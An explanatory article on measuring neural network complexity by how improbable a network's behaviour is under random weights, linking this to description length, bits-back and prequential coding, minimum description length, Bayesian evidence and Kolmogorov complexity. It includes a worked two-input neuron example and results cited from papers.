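# Description length and complexity of neural networks, measured by how improbable their behaviour is under random weights

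## Networks, behaviours and the probability of drawing one at random

One way to measure the complexity of a neural network is to ask how probable its behaviour is when the network's weights are drawn at random. Some behaviours are common under random weights, while others are so rare that no feasible amount of sampling would produce them. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability gives a description length in bits, so less probable behaviours have longer descriptions and count as more complex. The idea has roots in coding theory, Bayesian statistics and statistical physics. Deep learning researchers took it up mainly because it might explain why very large networks work on data they were not trained on.

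### Weights, training and the puzzle of generalisation

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the fixed part of the formula, which sets the number of layers, the number of simple units in each layer and which units feed which. Training starts with random weights and changes them gradually to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples called the training data. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly uses a small batch of these examples to work out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, then makes that change. Researchers hold back other examples as test data, and a network generalises when it does well on those too.

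Classical statistics gives a reason to expect neural networks to generalise badly. A model with more adjustable numbers than data points can usually fit whatever answers it is given, right or wrong, so a good fit is no evidence of a real pattern. Neural networks have far more weights than data points. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), for example, used image classifiers with at least 75,958 weights and training sets of 30 to 600 images. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues put random labels on the photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and networks memorised the random labels in not much more time than they needed for the true ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) takes this experiment as a starting point. Some weight settings therefore fit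 the training data without generalising at all, and SGD can reach them. On real data, SGD mostly reaches settings that do generalise, and researchers still disagree about why.

Random weights produce some functions more often than others, but a count of functions treats them all equally. Counting makes it harder to explain why trained networks generalize, because nearly all the functions that fit a given training set do no better than chance on other inputs.

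### The map from weights to behaviour

Valle Pérez and colleagues define the parameter-function map as the map from each setting θ of the weights to the function f_θ that the network computes with them. The map is many-to-one. For instance, exchanging two units of the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Some functions are produced by more of weight space than others.

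Measuring how much of weight space produces a given behaviour requires a way to weight different regions. The usual choice is the prior, which is the probability distribution over weights before training. In practice, this is the Gaussian or uniform distribution that the programmer uses to initialise the network. Together with the architecture, it determines a prior over functions (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026). Plain volume works less well because it can be infinite. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and found several pixels that none of the held-out images use. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images, so the region of equivalent networks has infinite volume, although its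 probability under a Gaussian is at most 1.

A behavioural region is the set of weight settings whose behaviour meets a stated condition. Researchers use several conditions, and the choice matters.

Two networks can be counted as behaving the same if they compute exactly the same function on a finite set of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so its function is a string of 128 zeros and ones. Each weight setting produces exactly one string, so the regions of weight space that produce different strings do not overlap, and their probabilities add up to 1. Statistical physicists divided weight space in the same way for the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. In *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights*, the input patterns divide the weight space into cells, one for each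 string of outputs. A typical cell has volume 2^(−Nk), where N is the number of weights, so Nk is a length in bits, with k bits per weight.

A looser condition requires only that the loss on some dataset be below a threshold. The region of weights that meet this condition includes weights for every function that fits the data well enough, regardless of what the function does on other inputs. The region's size therefore measures how likely random weights are to succeed at the task, and describes any one network only indirectly.

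The remaining version requires a network to behave almost identically to a particular trained network, called the anchor. A language model's output for each input is a probability distribution over possible next words. If the anchor gives the distribution p and another network gives q, the KL divergence from p to q is Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero only when the two agree. The region around an anchor θ contains every θ′ for which the average of this divergence over the inputs is below a threshold ε. Scherlis and Belrose mostly set ε to 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If the anchor gives two outcomes 50 per cent each, this threshold allows a shift to about 57 and 43 per cent. Computing the divergence requires inputs but not their correct answers. The choice of inputs could still matter, but in later experiments on small networks, EleutherAI, the research group where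 Scherlis and Belrose did this work, found no significant difference between uniform inputs and inputs based on the training data. Regions around different anchors can overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.

For a region R of any of these kinds, with probability P(R) under the prior, the central definition is

complexity of R = −log P(R).

The description length is in bits if the logarithm is base 2, nats if it is natural, and powers of ten if it is base 10. One power of ten is 3.322 bits or 2.303 nats. Halving the probability adds one bit. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of drawing the small language model Pythia 31M at one in 10^(3.6×10⁸), which is a description length of about 8.3×10⁸ nats or 1.2×10⁹ bits. The KL threshold is also in nats, but it limits how far the outputs may differ rather than measuring description length.

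### A neuron with two inputs

A single threshold neuron with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Xie (2026) traces threshold neurons back to McCulloch and Pitts in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*. The inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each +1 or −1, and the output is sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). The prior draws w₁, w₂ and b independently from the standard Gaussian distribution.

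There are four possible inputs and so 2⁴ = 16 conceivable functions. Treat (w₁, w₂, b) as a point in three-dimensional space. For each input, the sum inside the sign is zero on a plane through the origin:

- input (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b = 0
- input (1, −1): w₁ − w₂ + b = 0
- input (−1, 1): −w₁ + w₂ + b = 0
- input (−1, −1): −w₁ − w₂ + b = 0

The neuron outputs +1 for an input on one side of that input's plane and −1 on the other. Points on the same side of each of the four planes give the same function, so each piece into which the planes cut the space corresponds to a different function. Each piece is a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying w₁, w₂ and b by the same positive number does not change any output. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, develops this correspondence for n inputs, with 2ⁿ hyperplanes in a space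 of n + 1 dimensions.

Only 14 of the 16 functions have a cone. This matches a classical upper bound that Xie quotes, twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(2ⁿ − 1, j) for j from 0 to n, which gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 for two inputs. The missing functions are XOR, which is +1 exactly when the inputs differ, and its negation. The sums for the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, and so do the sums for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). XOR needs the first two sums to be negative and the other two to be positive, so b would have to be both negative and positive. No weights can satisfy this, so XOR has probability 0 and infinite length.

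The probabilities of the other functions are easy to find because the Gaussian has the same density in every direction. The probability of a cone is therefore the fraction of a sphere around the origin that the cone covers, which is its solid angle divided by 4π.

AND is +1 only at (1, 1), which requires w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0. The condition at (−1, −1) then follows. These three inequalities define a cone bounded by three planes, which cuts a triangle out of the unit sphere. The area of a spherical triangle is the sum of its angles minus π. The perpendiculars to any two of the planes, pointing into the cone, have a cosine of −1/3 between them. The angle between them is therefore 109.47°, and the faces of the cone meet at 180° − 109.47° = 70.53°, or 1.2310 radians. The area of the triangle is 3 × 1.2310 − π = 0.5513. Dividing by the sphere's area, 4π = 12.566,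 gives a probability of 0.0439, which corresponds to −log₂ 0.0439 = 4.51 bits.

Seven other functions have the same probability. They are OR and all the others that give one answer for three inputs and the opposite answer for the fourth. Changing the sign of w₁, w₂ or b maps their cones onto one another without changing the Gaussian. The eight functions have a total probability of 0.351.

The constant function +1 requires b > |w₁| + |w₂|. The function that copies x₁ requires w₁ > |w₂| + |b|, which is a rotation of the same cone. The two constants, the copies of x₁ and x₂, and the negations of those copies all have cones of this shape, so these six functions split the remaining probability of 0.649 equally, at 0.108 each. A direct calculation gives the same value. Four planes bound each cone, and adjacent faces meet at 109.47°, or 1.9106 radians. The cone therefore cuts the unit sphere in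 a four-sided figure of area 4 × 1.9106 − 2π = 1.359, which is 0.108 of the sphere's area.

| Function | How many | Solid angle | Probability of each | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 1.359 | 0.108 | 3.21 |
| One variable or its negation | 4 | 1.359 | 0.108 | 3.21 |
| AND/OR type | 8 | 0.551 | 0.044 | 4.51 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

If the 14 functions were equally likely, each would have a description length of log₂ 14 = 3.81 bits. The six that depend on at most one input have shorter descriptions than that, and the eight that need both inputs have longer ones. Other reasonable measures of complexity rank the functions differently. Anthony studies the specification number, which is the smallest number of labelled examples that distinguish a function from all other threshold functions. It equals the number of faces of the function's cone. AND needs three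 examples and a constant function needs all four, so AND is simpler by this measure.

The ranking also depends on the prior and on how the inputs are encoded. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a neuron with no b and inputs of 0 and 1. They proved that the number of input combinations for which the output is 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, whenever the prior is symmetric under a change of sign of each weight. With two inputs and Gaussian weights, OR then has probability 1/4, since it only needs both weights to be positive. The function that copies x₁ has probability 1/8, since it needs w₁ positive, w₂ negative and w₁ larger in size. OR therefore takes 2 bits and the copy takes 3, the reverse of their order in the table. With inputs of ±1 and still no b, only the four functions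 of one variable are possible, at 2 bits each. If b is restored and its variance grows without limit, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches 1/2.

The description length therefore depends on the architecture, the input encoding and the prior as well as the function. XOR is easy to describe in words, and its length is infinite only because a single neuron cannot compute it. Mingard and colleagues show that 2ⁿ⁻¹ hidden units of a common kind are enough to express every yes-or-no function of n inputs, so XOR, which has two inputs, has a finite length in a network with two such units.

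Suppose the training set has only two points, (1, 1) with answer +1 and (−1, −1) with answer −1. Four functions fit: the copy of x₁, the copy of x₂, AND and OR. The region of zero training error is the union of their cones, with probability 0.304, or 1.72 bits. Redrawing random weights until they fit would give the copy of x₁ 36 per cent of the time and AND 14 per cent of the time. This preference for the copy of x₁ over AND helps on the two inputs outside the training set if the true function is x₁, but hurts if it is AND. Pakman and colleagues make the general point that whether a solution generalises depends on the target and the test data, so it cannot be determined from the training set alone.

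This small example makes it easier to separate three questions that are often confused for large networks. The first is whether −log₂ P is the length of an actual description. This is straightforward for the 14 cones, because they do not overlap and their probabilities add up to 1, but overlapping regions around anchors need a further argument. The second is whether −log₂ P can be measured. Here the area of a spherical triangle was enough, but there is no such formula for Pythia 31M, and random draws would in practice never hit the region. The third is whether −log₂ P predicts generalisation. Even a correctly measured length might not, because SGD does not draw weights from the prior. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* addresses one part of that problem, namely whether any bias towards simplicity at initialisation remains visible after training. According to Pakman and colleagues,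 direct comparisons of random sampling with SGD have given conflicting results.

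## Why an improbable region has a long description

−log₂ P is a description length only if there is a message of about that many bits from which someone else could recover the object. Showing this for a region around a trained network requires a trick from the early 1990s that subtracts part of the message's length.

### Codes from probabilities

A prefix code gives each possible object a string of zeros and ones, its codeword, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. A receiver who reads the bits one at a time then knows where each codeword ends. This requirement limits how many short codewords there can be. Imagine producing an endless string of bits by tossing a fair coin. The string starts with a given codeword of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). It cannot start with two different codewords, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities therefore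 add up to at most 1:

Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1.

This is Kraft's inequality. The converse also holds. If probabilities P(x) add up to at most 1, the lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole numbers, satisfy the inequality, so a prefix code with those lengths exists. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a single distribution determines a code that is optimal up to one bit.

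In the neuron example, rounding up gives 4-bit codewords to the six most common functions and 5-bit codewords to the eight AND-type functions. The Kraft sum is 6/16 + 8/32 = 0.625, which is below the limit of 1, so a code with these lengths exists. Its average length is 4.35 bits, against 3.67 before rounding. Rounding adds less than one bit to a message, which does not matter for descriptions millions of bits long. According to *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), arithmetic coding, which turns a whole sequence into one message, achieves the unrounded lengths with little overhead.

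The sender and receiver only have to agree on P, which need not be the true distribution of anything. A poorly chosen P still gives a valid code, but the code is longer on average.

### Two-part codes and imprecise weights

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which goes back to Rissanen's work of the 1970s, prefers the model that allows the shortest message. Suppose Alice has a set of inputs with their labels and Bob has the inputs only. Alice could send the labels raw, at log₂ K bits each if there are K classes. Or she could send Bob a network first and then the information that he still needs to get every label right:

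total length = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

L(θ) is the number of bits needed to describe the weights θ, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of input i. The second term is the usual training loss, measured in bits and summed over the training set. A more complex network has to save at least as many bits on the labels as it adds to L(θ).

Sending the weights at the standard 32 bits each can take far more bits than sending the labels directly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that one million weights take 32 million bits at this precision. The 50,000 labels of the CIFAR-10 training set take only 166,000 bits uncompressed. Alice also can't use −log₂ of the prior density at θ as the number of bits, because a density is not a probability. Under a continuous prior, a single exact point has probability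 0 and would need infinitely many bits, so she has to choose a finite precision.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, worked out how the description length of a weight depends on its precision. Rounding a weight w to a grid of spacing t puts it in a cell with prior probability of about t × ρ(w), where ρ is the prior density, so describing it takes about −log₂ t − log₂ ρ(w) bits. Halving the spacing adds one bit per weight. If t is fixed and the prior is Gaussian, only the second term varies, and it grows with the square of the weight. Minimising the total description length then amounts to adding a penalty on squared weights to the loss, which is standard weight decay. Hinton and van Camp thought this code very wasteful, since it sends every weight to the same precision whether or not the network's predictions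 depend on it.

Suppose a weight can lie anywhere in a certain eighth of its prior range without much effect on the outputs. Specifying that eighth takes three bits, while a precise value might take 20 or 30. Because the fractions for separate weights multiply, their bits add up to −log₂ of the fraction of the prior volume that the box of tolerated values fills. A region therefore takes fewer bits to describe than a point, and a large region takes fewer than a small one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) built a training algorithm on this idea in *Flat Minima*. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and argued that such regions correspond to simple networks that overfit little.

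### The bits-back argument

The tolerated region of a real network is not a box, and describing its shape would take bits too. The bits-back argument avoids the need to describe it. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits Wallace with introducing the argument in 1990, and Hinton and van Camp applied it to neural networks. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the architecture, the prior ρ, a very fine grid of spacing t for each of the N weights, and a learning algorithm that turns labelled data into a distribution Q over weights. They then proceed as follows.

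1. Alice runs the learning algorithm on her labelled data and obtains Q.
2. She draws one precise weight setting θ from Q. For randomness she uses a string of random-looking bits, such as a compressed file that she wants Bob to have anyway. The draw uses up −log₂(tᴺ Q(θ)) bits of the file.
3. She sends θ with the code that belongs to the prior, which takes −log₂(tᴺ ρ(θ)) bits.
4. She sends the labels with the code that belongs to p_θ, which takes −Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits.
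5. Bob decodes θ and then the labels. He now has the same labelled data as Alice, so he runs the same learning algorithm, obtains Q and works out which bits of the file must have led her to θ.

Bob has received part of the file without Alice sending it separately, so she can subtract those bits from the length of her message. This leaves log₂(Q(θ)/ρ(θ)) bits for the weights. The grid spacing cancels, and the average over Q is KL(Q‖ρ). For example, a single weight might have a uniform prior between 0 and 1, a Q that is uniform over one eighth of that range, and a grid of 2²⁰ points. Alice sends 20 bits and Bob recovers 17, so the net length is 3 bits. With 2³⁰ points, she sends 30 and he recovers 27, so the net length is still 3 bits.

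Now let Q be the prior restricted to a region A, written ρ_A. Its density is ρ(θ)/P(A) inside A and zero outside. The ratio of Q to ρ is therefore 1/P(A) at every point of A, and

KL(ρ_A ‖ ρ) = ∫_A (ρ(θ)/P(A)) log₂(1/P(A)) dθ = −log₂ P(A).

This identity also resolves the problem of overlap between the regions around different anchors, because Alice gives codewords to grid points, which do not overlap. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) use another method, which extends the two-part code to singular models. They choose a finite set of representative distributions and give each one a codeword of length log(total volume / its volume).

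Bits-back requires Bob to reconstruct A, which he cannot do if Alice chose her anchor by a private method. A different protocol avoids this problem. Alice and Bob use the same random number generator to draw an endless list of weight settings from the prior, and Alice sends the position of the first one that lands in A. She needs about 1/P(A) draws to find it, so the position takes about −log₂ P(A) bits to write down. This protocol turns Guess and Check into a code, and is a simple case of relative entropy coding. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses relative entropy coding for large models. By that paper's bound, a more refined version of the protocol would add at most 66 bits on average to the estimated 1.2×10⁹-bit description of Pythia 31M, although nobody could make that many draws.

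Scherlis and Belrose write their description length with a uniform distribution over A in place of the restricted prior:

KL(Unif(A) ‖ ρ) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(xᵢ)],

where E is the average over weights θ drawn uniformly from A. (The published formula lacks the minus sign before the data term.) If the prior is uniform as well, the first term is again −log₂ P(A). With a Gaussian prior it is larger. Its value falls as the volume of A grows, and rises with the average squared distance of A's points from the origin, in units of the prior's standard deviations. More generally, any distribution Q that stays inside A satisfies

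KL(Q ‖ ρ) = −log₂ P(A) + KL(Q ‖ ρ_A),

so the restricted prior gives the cheapest code and every other choice pays extra. Consider one weight with a standard Gaussian prior that can take any value from −5 to 5 without effect. That range holds nearly all the probability, so the restricted prior costs less than a millionth of a bit. The uniform distribution costs 4 bits, because it often picks values such as 4 that are rare under the prior. On a region that stretches to infinity, as happens with the weights of unused pixels, no uniform distribution exists at all.

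### When it pays to accept errors

Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels from two classes, which take 1,000 bits to send uncompressed. One region of weight space has probability 2^(−100). Its networks get 5 per cent of the labels wrong and give probability 0.95 to the answer they favour on each input. The average code length per label is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits, so the labels take 286 bits. Adding 100 bits for the region brings the message to 386 bits. Another region has probability 2^(−600), and its networks get every label right with certainty, so its message takes 600 bits for the region and none for the labels. The error-free region would need a probability of at least 2^(−386) to give a message as short as the first region's.

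If the labels are random, a network can almost never shorten their description. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 inputs, and the error-free regions for different labellings do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. Fewer than one labelling in 1,000 can therefore have an error-free region of probability above 2^(−990), which would save 10 bits. Blier and Ollivier prove a limit of this kind for every possible code. They also trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, with true and with random labels. Ordinary SGD can fit the random labels. But when they trained the network to minimise the bits-back length instead, the description length of the random labels settled at the length of the uncompressed labels, with no information in the weights. With true labels, the total description was shorter than the uncompressed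 labels, and the weights accounted for half of that total.

### The marginal likelihood as the best code

A region with a sharp edge is usually not the best choice of Q, since some of the networks in it fit the labels better than others. The best choice follows from Bayes' rule. The marginal likelihood is

Z = ∫ ρ(θ) p_θ(y | x) dθ,

the probability that the model gives to all the labels together when one averages over the prior. The posterior is the distribution ρ(θ) p_θ(y | x)/Z, which is the prior reweighted by how well each network fits. For every Q, the bits-back length is

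KL(Q ‖ ρ) − E_Q[log₂ p_θ(y | x)] = −log₂ Z + KL(Q ‖ posterior).

The last term is zero only if Q is the posterior, so no bits-back code with this prior can be shorter than −log₂ Z. In the example with 1,000 labels, the region with 5 per cent errors contributes 2^(−386) to Z by itself, so the best code takes 386 bits or fewer.

If each network gives the labels a probability of either 1 or 0, Z is the probability of the error-free region. For the two-input neuron with its two training points, Z is 0.304, so encoding the two labels takes 1.72 bits instead of 2.

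MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, states the razor as the advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits the data. Bayesian comparison of models by Z follows this advice without an added penalty for complexity. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* he shows why for a model with one weight w. The prior for w has some width, and after the data have come in, the posterior is a peak with a smaller width. To a good approximation,

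Z ≈ p(data | best w) × (posterior width / prior width).

The ratio of widths, called the Occam factor, is the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible given the data. With several weights, it becomes a ratio of volumes. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the two-part code again, in which the best network codes the labels and the weights are sent only as precisely as the data justify. If the data narrow each of ten weights to an eighth of its prior width, the Occam factor is 2^(−30) and the weights take 30 bits to send. This does not establish whether models with a high Z also generalise well.

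### Predicting the labels one at a time

Alice can reach the length −log₂ Z without sending any weights. In the neuron example, the first label, +1 at (1, 1), has probability 1/2 under the prior, so it takes 1 bit. Among the weights that give this label, a fraction 0.304/0.5 = 0.608 also give −1 at (−1, −1), so the second label takes 0.72 bits. The total is 1.72 bits, as before.

A prequential ("predictive sequential") code predicts each label from the earlier ones. Averaging over all weights is infeasible for a large network, but Alice and Bob can use ordinary training instead. They start from the same untrained network and the same random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, and both train on it. She encodes the next block using the trained network's probabilities, both train again on all the labels so far, and they repeat this until she has sent every block. *Excess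 Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) stresses that Bob can copy every update exactly, so he ends up with Alice's network without her sending it.

Blier and Ollivier compared this with the older approach, the variational code, which is a bits-back code where Q is an independent Gaussian for each weight. A training algorithm adjusts the means and variances to make the message as short as possible. Their results below are in thousands of bits, and entries marked ">" count only the weights.

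| Code | MNIST, 60,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | > 8,600 | > 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | > 400 | > 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The text of the paper gives the length of the variational code on MNIST as 24.1 rather than 22.2. On either figure, the prequential code was less than a fifth as long on MNIST, and it was about half as long on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network with the shortest variational code classified fewer than 70 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 93 per cent for the prequential one.

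This was surprising because variational training minimises the code length directly and SGD does not. Blier and Ollivier doubted that the prior was the cause, since Gaussian priors of various widths gave similar results. They suspected imperfect optimisation, or a Gaussian Q that matched the posterior poorly. A Gaussian with independent weights covers roughly an ellipsoid aligned with the weight axes. If the region of good networks is long and crooked, an ellipsoid that fits inside it fills very little of it, and the code is much longer than the region's true probability requires. They also left open the possibility that the exact Bayesian code is longer than the prequential one, in which case a better estimate of the volume would not close the gap.

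### Prequential codes for large models

A prequential message contains both the labels and the network, so its length does not directly give the complexity of the network. A common remedy, used in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), is to subtract the number of bits it takes to encode the same data with the final network. On a plot of the loss on each new block of data, this difference is the area between the curve and the final loss. It is easy to compute from a training run, but Qiu and colleagues object that it is a heuristic, and nobody has a decoder that recovers the network from that many bits.

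Yang and colleagues have since given the subtraction a partial justification. They prove that, on average over training sets, the difference is at least the description length of the trained weights. If training involves random choices that Alice and Bob do not share, this is the net length after subtracting the bits recovered by bits-back coding. The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least the probability with which one could guess them from the weights and the inputs. This condition fails for a network that underfits and for one that memorises so strongly that the labels can be guessed from its weights, and Yang and colleagues have no direct way to check it. Three of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100 had a negative difference, which cannot bound any length, and all three were badly underfit. Their theorem also uses as its prior the distribution of weights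 that training produces for the given inputs, rather than the distribution used for initialisation.

Prequential codes have another weakness with large generative models: most of their length encodes the unpredictable part of the data. Qiu and colleagues trained models of 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens of text or images, and the prequential codes were longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each. Their requential code drops the requirement to reproduce the actual data. A student model generates candidate training samples from its own distribution, and a teacher model, which trains on real data, picks one of them. Only the pick is recorded, which takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, so the message is short wherever the two models already agree. This code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token, and its total length was under 4 bits per weight. For language models trained on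 about 20 tokens per weight, the usual recommendation for a fixed amount of compute, it was close to 1 bit per weight. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. However, the code describes the student, not the teacher, and its length can only grow during training, even if the student forgets what it learned earlier.

### Why volume gives an upper bound

All these codes can describe networks that have learned the same thing, and their lengths differ by large factors. A code shows that a network needs no more than so many bits, and a better code may need fewer. For volumes one can write down the excess. Let A_D be the region that belongs to a dataset D, and draw weights θ from the prior restricted to A_D. Averaged over datasets,

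E[−log₂ P(A_D)] = I(D; θ) + KL(Q̄ ‖ ρ).

I(D; θ) is the mutual information, the number of bits the weights contain about the dataset, and Q̄ is the distribution of θ when the dataset varies too. The last term is never negative, so the description length is on average an upper bound on the information learned. The bound is loose if training regularly moves the weights to regions that are improbable under the initial prior, whatever the dataset.

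If the region surrounds an anchor, the length also includes bits unrelated to data. An untrained network has a long description even though it has learned nothing, because the networks that behave almost identically to it fill only a small part of weight space. Most of that description specifies which random network it is, which Alice and Bob could have agreed on with a shared seed.

Copies of the network elsewhere in weight space add to the excess. Reordering the 200 units of a hidden layer gives up to 200! weight settings with the same function, and a local volume covers the region around only one of them. With three such layers, leaving out the other copies can add as many as 3,736 bits, nearly as much as the 4,100 bits of the whole prequential message for MNIST. In networks whose units output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, multiplying all the weights into a unit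 by ten and dividing those out of it by ten also leaves the function unchanged, but the region around the new anchor generally has a different probability. Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings in 2017 to show that sharp minima can generalise as well as flat ones.

The estimate for Pythia 31M shows how loose the bound can be. It is 1.2×10⁹ bits, or about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights. Storing the weights at ordinary precision takes only 32 bits each, and they cannot contain more information than that.

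## Kolmogorov complexity and the bias of random networks towards simple functions

A prior over weights gives one code among many, and the estimate for Pythia 31M shows how wasteful that code can be. Kolmogorov complexity avoids the choice of code by using the length of the shortest description that any computer program can decode. If −log₂ P were always close to Kolmogorov complexity, it would measure a function's complexity almost independently of the network. Levin proved in 1974 that the two quantities agree to within a constant for random computer programs. For random networks, −log₂ P cannot be much smaller than Kolmogorov complexity, but it can be much larger.

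### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer U print x and stop. Here U can run any program, and its programs form a prefix code. A string with a pattern can have a program much shorter than itself. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* illustrates this with monkeys at typewriters that have M keys. A monkey types a particular text of 1,000 characters with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkeys type, the 21 characters of *print "01" 500 times;* produce the 1,000 digits 010101…, and a monkey types those 21 characters with probability 1/M²¹.

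K depends on U, but only to a limited extent. Another universal computer V can run U's programs through an interpreter, so its shortest program for x is longer than U's by at most the length of the interpreter. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) neglects this constant for very complex strings. An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible for a string of a billion bits, but it matters a great deal for a truth table of 128 bits, since someone could build a universal computer that prints that particular table in response to a one-bit program.

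No program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order until it found one with K above a million, and print it. Apart from some fixed code, this program only has to contain the number one million, which takes 20 bits. It would therefore be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's K being above a million. Upper limits on K are easier to get, because any program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length.

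### Levin's coding theorem

Now feed U the results of fair coin tosses. It reads a given program p of length |p| with probability 2^(−|p|), so it prints x with probability

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x.

This is the algorithmic probability of x. Levin's coding theorem relates it to the shortest program:

−log₂ m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below some constant for every x.

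One direction is easy to prove. The sum that defines m(x) includes the shortest program for x, which contributes 2^(−K(x)). So m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), and −log₂ m(x) is at most K(x).

The other direction requires showing that every x with a high m(x) has a short program, even if that probability comes from many long programs. A prefix code with lengths of about −log₂ m(x) would provide one, but the receiver cannot calculate m(x), because there is no general way to tell which programs will stop. The receiver can still approach m(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever a program p prints x and stops, the receiver adds 2^(−|p|) to a running estimate for x. Each time the estimate reaches a higher power of two, 2^(−k), the receiver gives x a new codeword of length k + 1.

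If m(x) is 0.3, for example, the estimate might rise from 0.05 to 0.13, 0.26 and finally 0.3. It reaches 1/32, then 1/8, then 1/4, so x gets codewords of 6, 4 and 3 bits. They add 1/64 + 1/16 + 1/8 = 0.203 to the Kraft sum, which is less than m(x). This works for every string. The codewords for x all have different lengths, and if the shortest has k + 1 bits, together they add at most 2^(−k), which is no more than m(x). Since the values of m add up to at most 1, a careful choice of codewords always leaves room for the next one. The shortest codeword for x has at most −log₂ m(x) + 2 bits. The decoding procedure has some fixed length c, so the procedure followed by the codeword is a program for x, and

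K(x) ≤ −log₂ m(x) + 2 + c.

### The half that survives for networks

In a network, the weights correspond to the program and the function corresponds to x. But a network is not a universal computer, because it performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are and cannot repeat a step until some condition holds. A function with a short program that loops may therefore need a large number of carefully set weights. The easy direction of Levin's theorem does not carry over to networks, because it relied on the shortest program for x being one of the possible inputs. The shortest program for a function is not a weight setting, so it adds nothing to the function's probability.

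The hard direction survives and becomes easy. Dingle and colleagues use a standard argument that works for any computable map. Every weight setting gives its function after a known number of steps, and weights stored at finite precision have finitely many settings. A program can therefore go through all the settings, list every function f with its probability P(f), and build a prefix code from the list. The codeword for f has about −log₂ P(f) bits, so

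K(f | map) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + O(1),

where K(f | map) is the length of the shortest program for f on a computer that already has a description of the architecture and the prior. Nobody could run this program for 31 million weights, but K counts the length of a program and not its running time.

If the computer doesn't already contain a description of the map, the program has to include one, which adds K(map) bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that K(map) grows only with the logarithm of the number n of inputs, while a typical truth table takes 2ⁿ bits, so K(map) is negligible for large n. It is not negligible for seven inputs, because a program that builds a neural network and lists its functions would hardly fit into 128 bits, the length of the truth table.

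To get a formula that they could test, Dingle and colleagues replaced K with a computable estimate K̃ and absorbed the unknown constants into two numbers, a > 0 and b:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b).

They present this step as an assumption, not a theorem. They expect it to work for maps that meet five conditions:

- The map itself has a much shorter description than a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs (for a network, more weight settings than functions), so that some outputs can be far more probable than others.
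- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mainly produce outputs like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to a compression algorithm.

They also derive a rough value for the slope, a ≈ log₂ N / max K̃, where N is the number of possible outputs. This estimate worked well on several maps unrelated to neural networks. One takes an RNA molecule of 55 bases to the shape it folds into. Half of all base sequences fold into fewer than 0.1 per cent of the shapes, and the probabilities of the sampled shapes followed the bound with a = 0.32.

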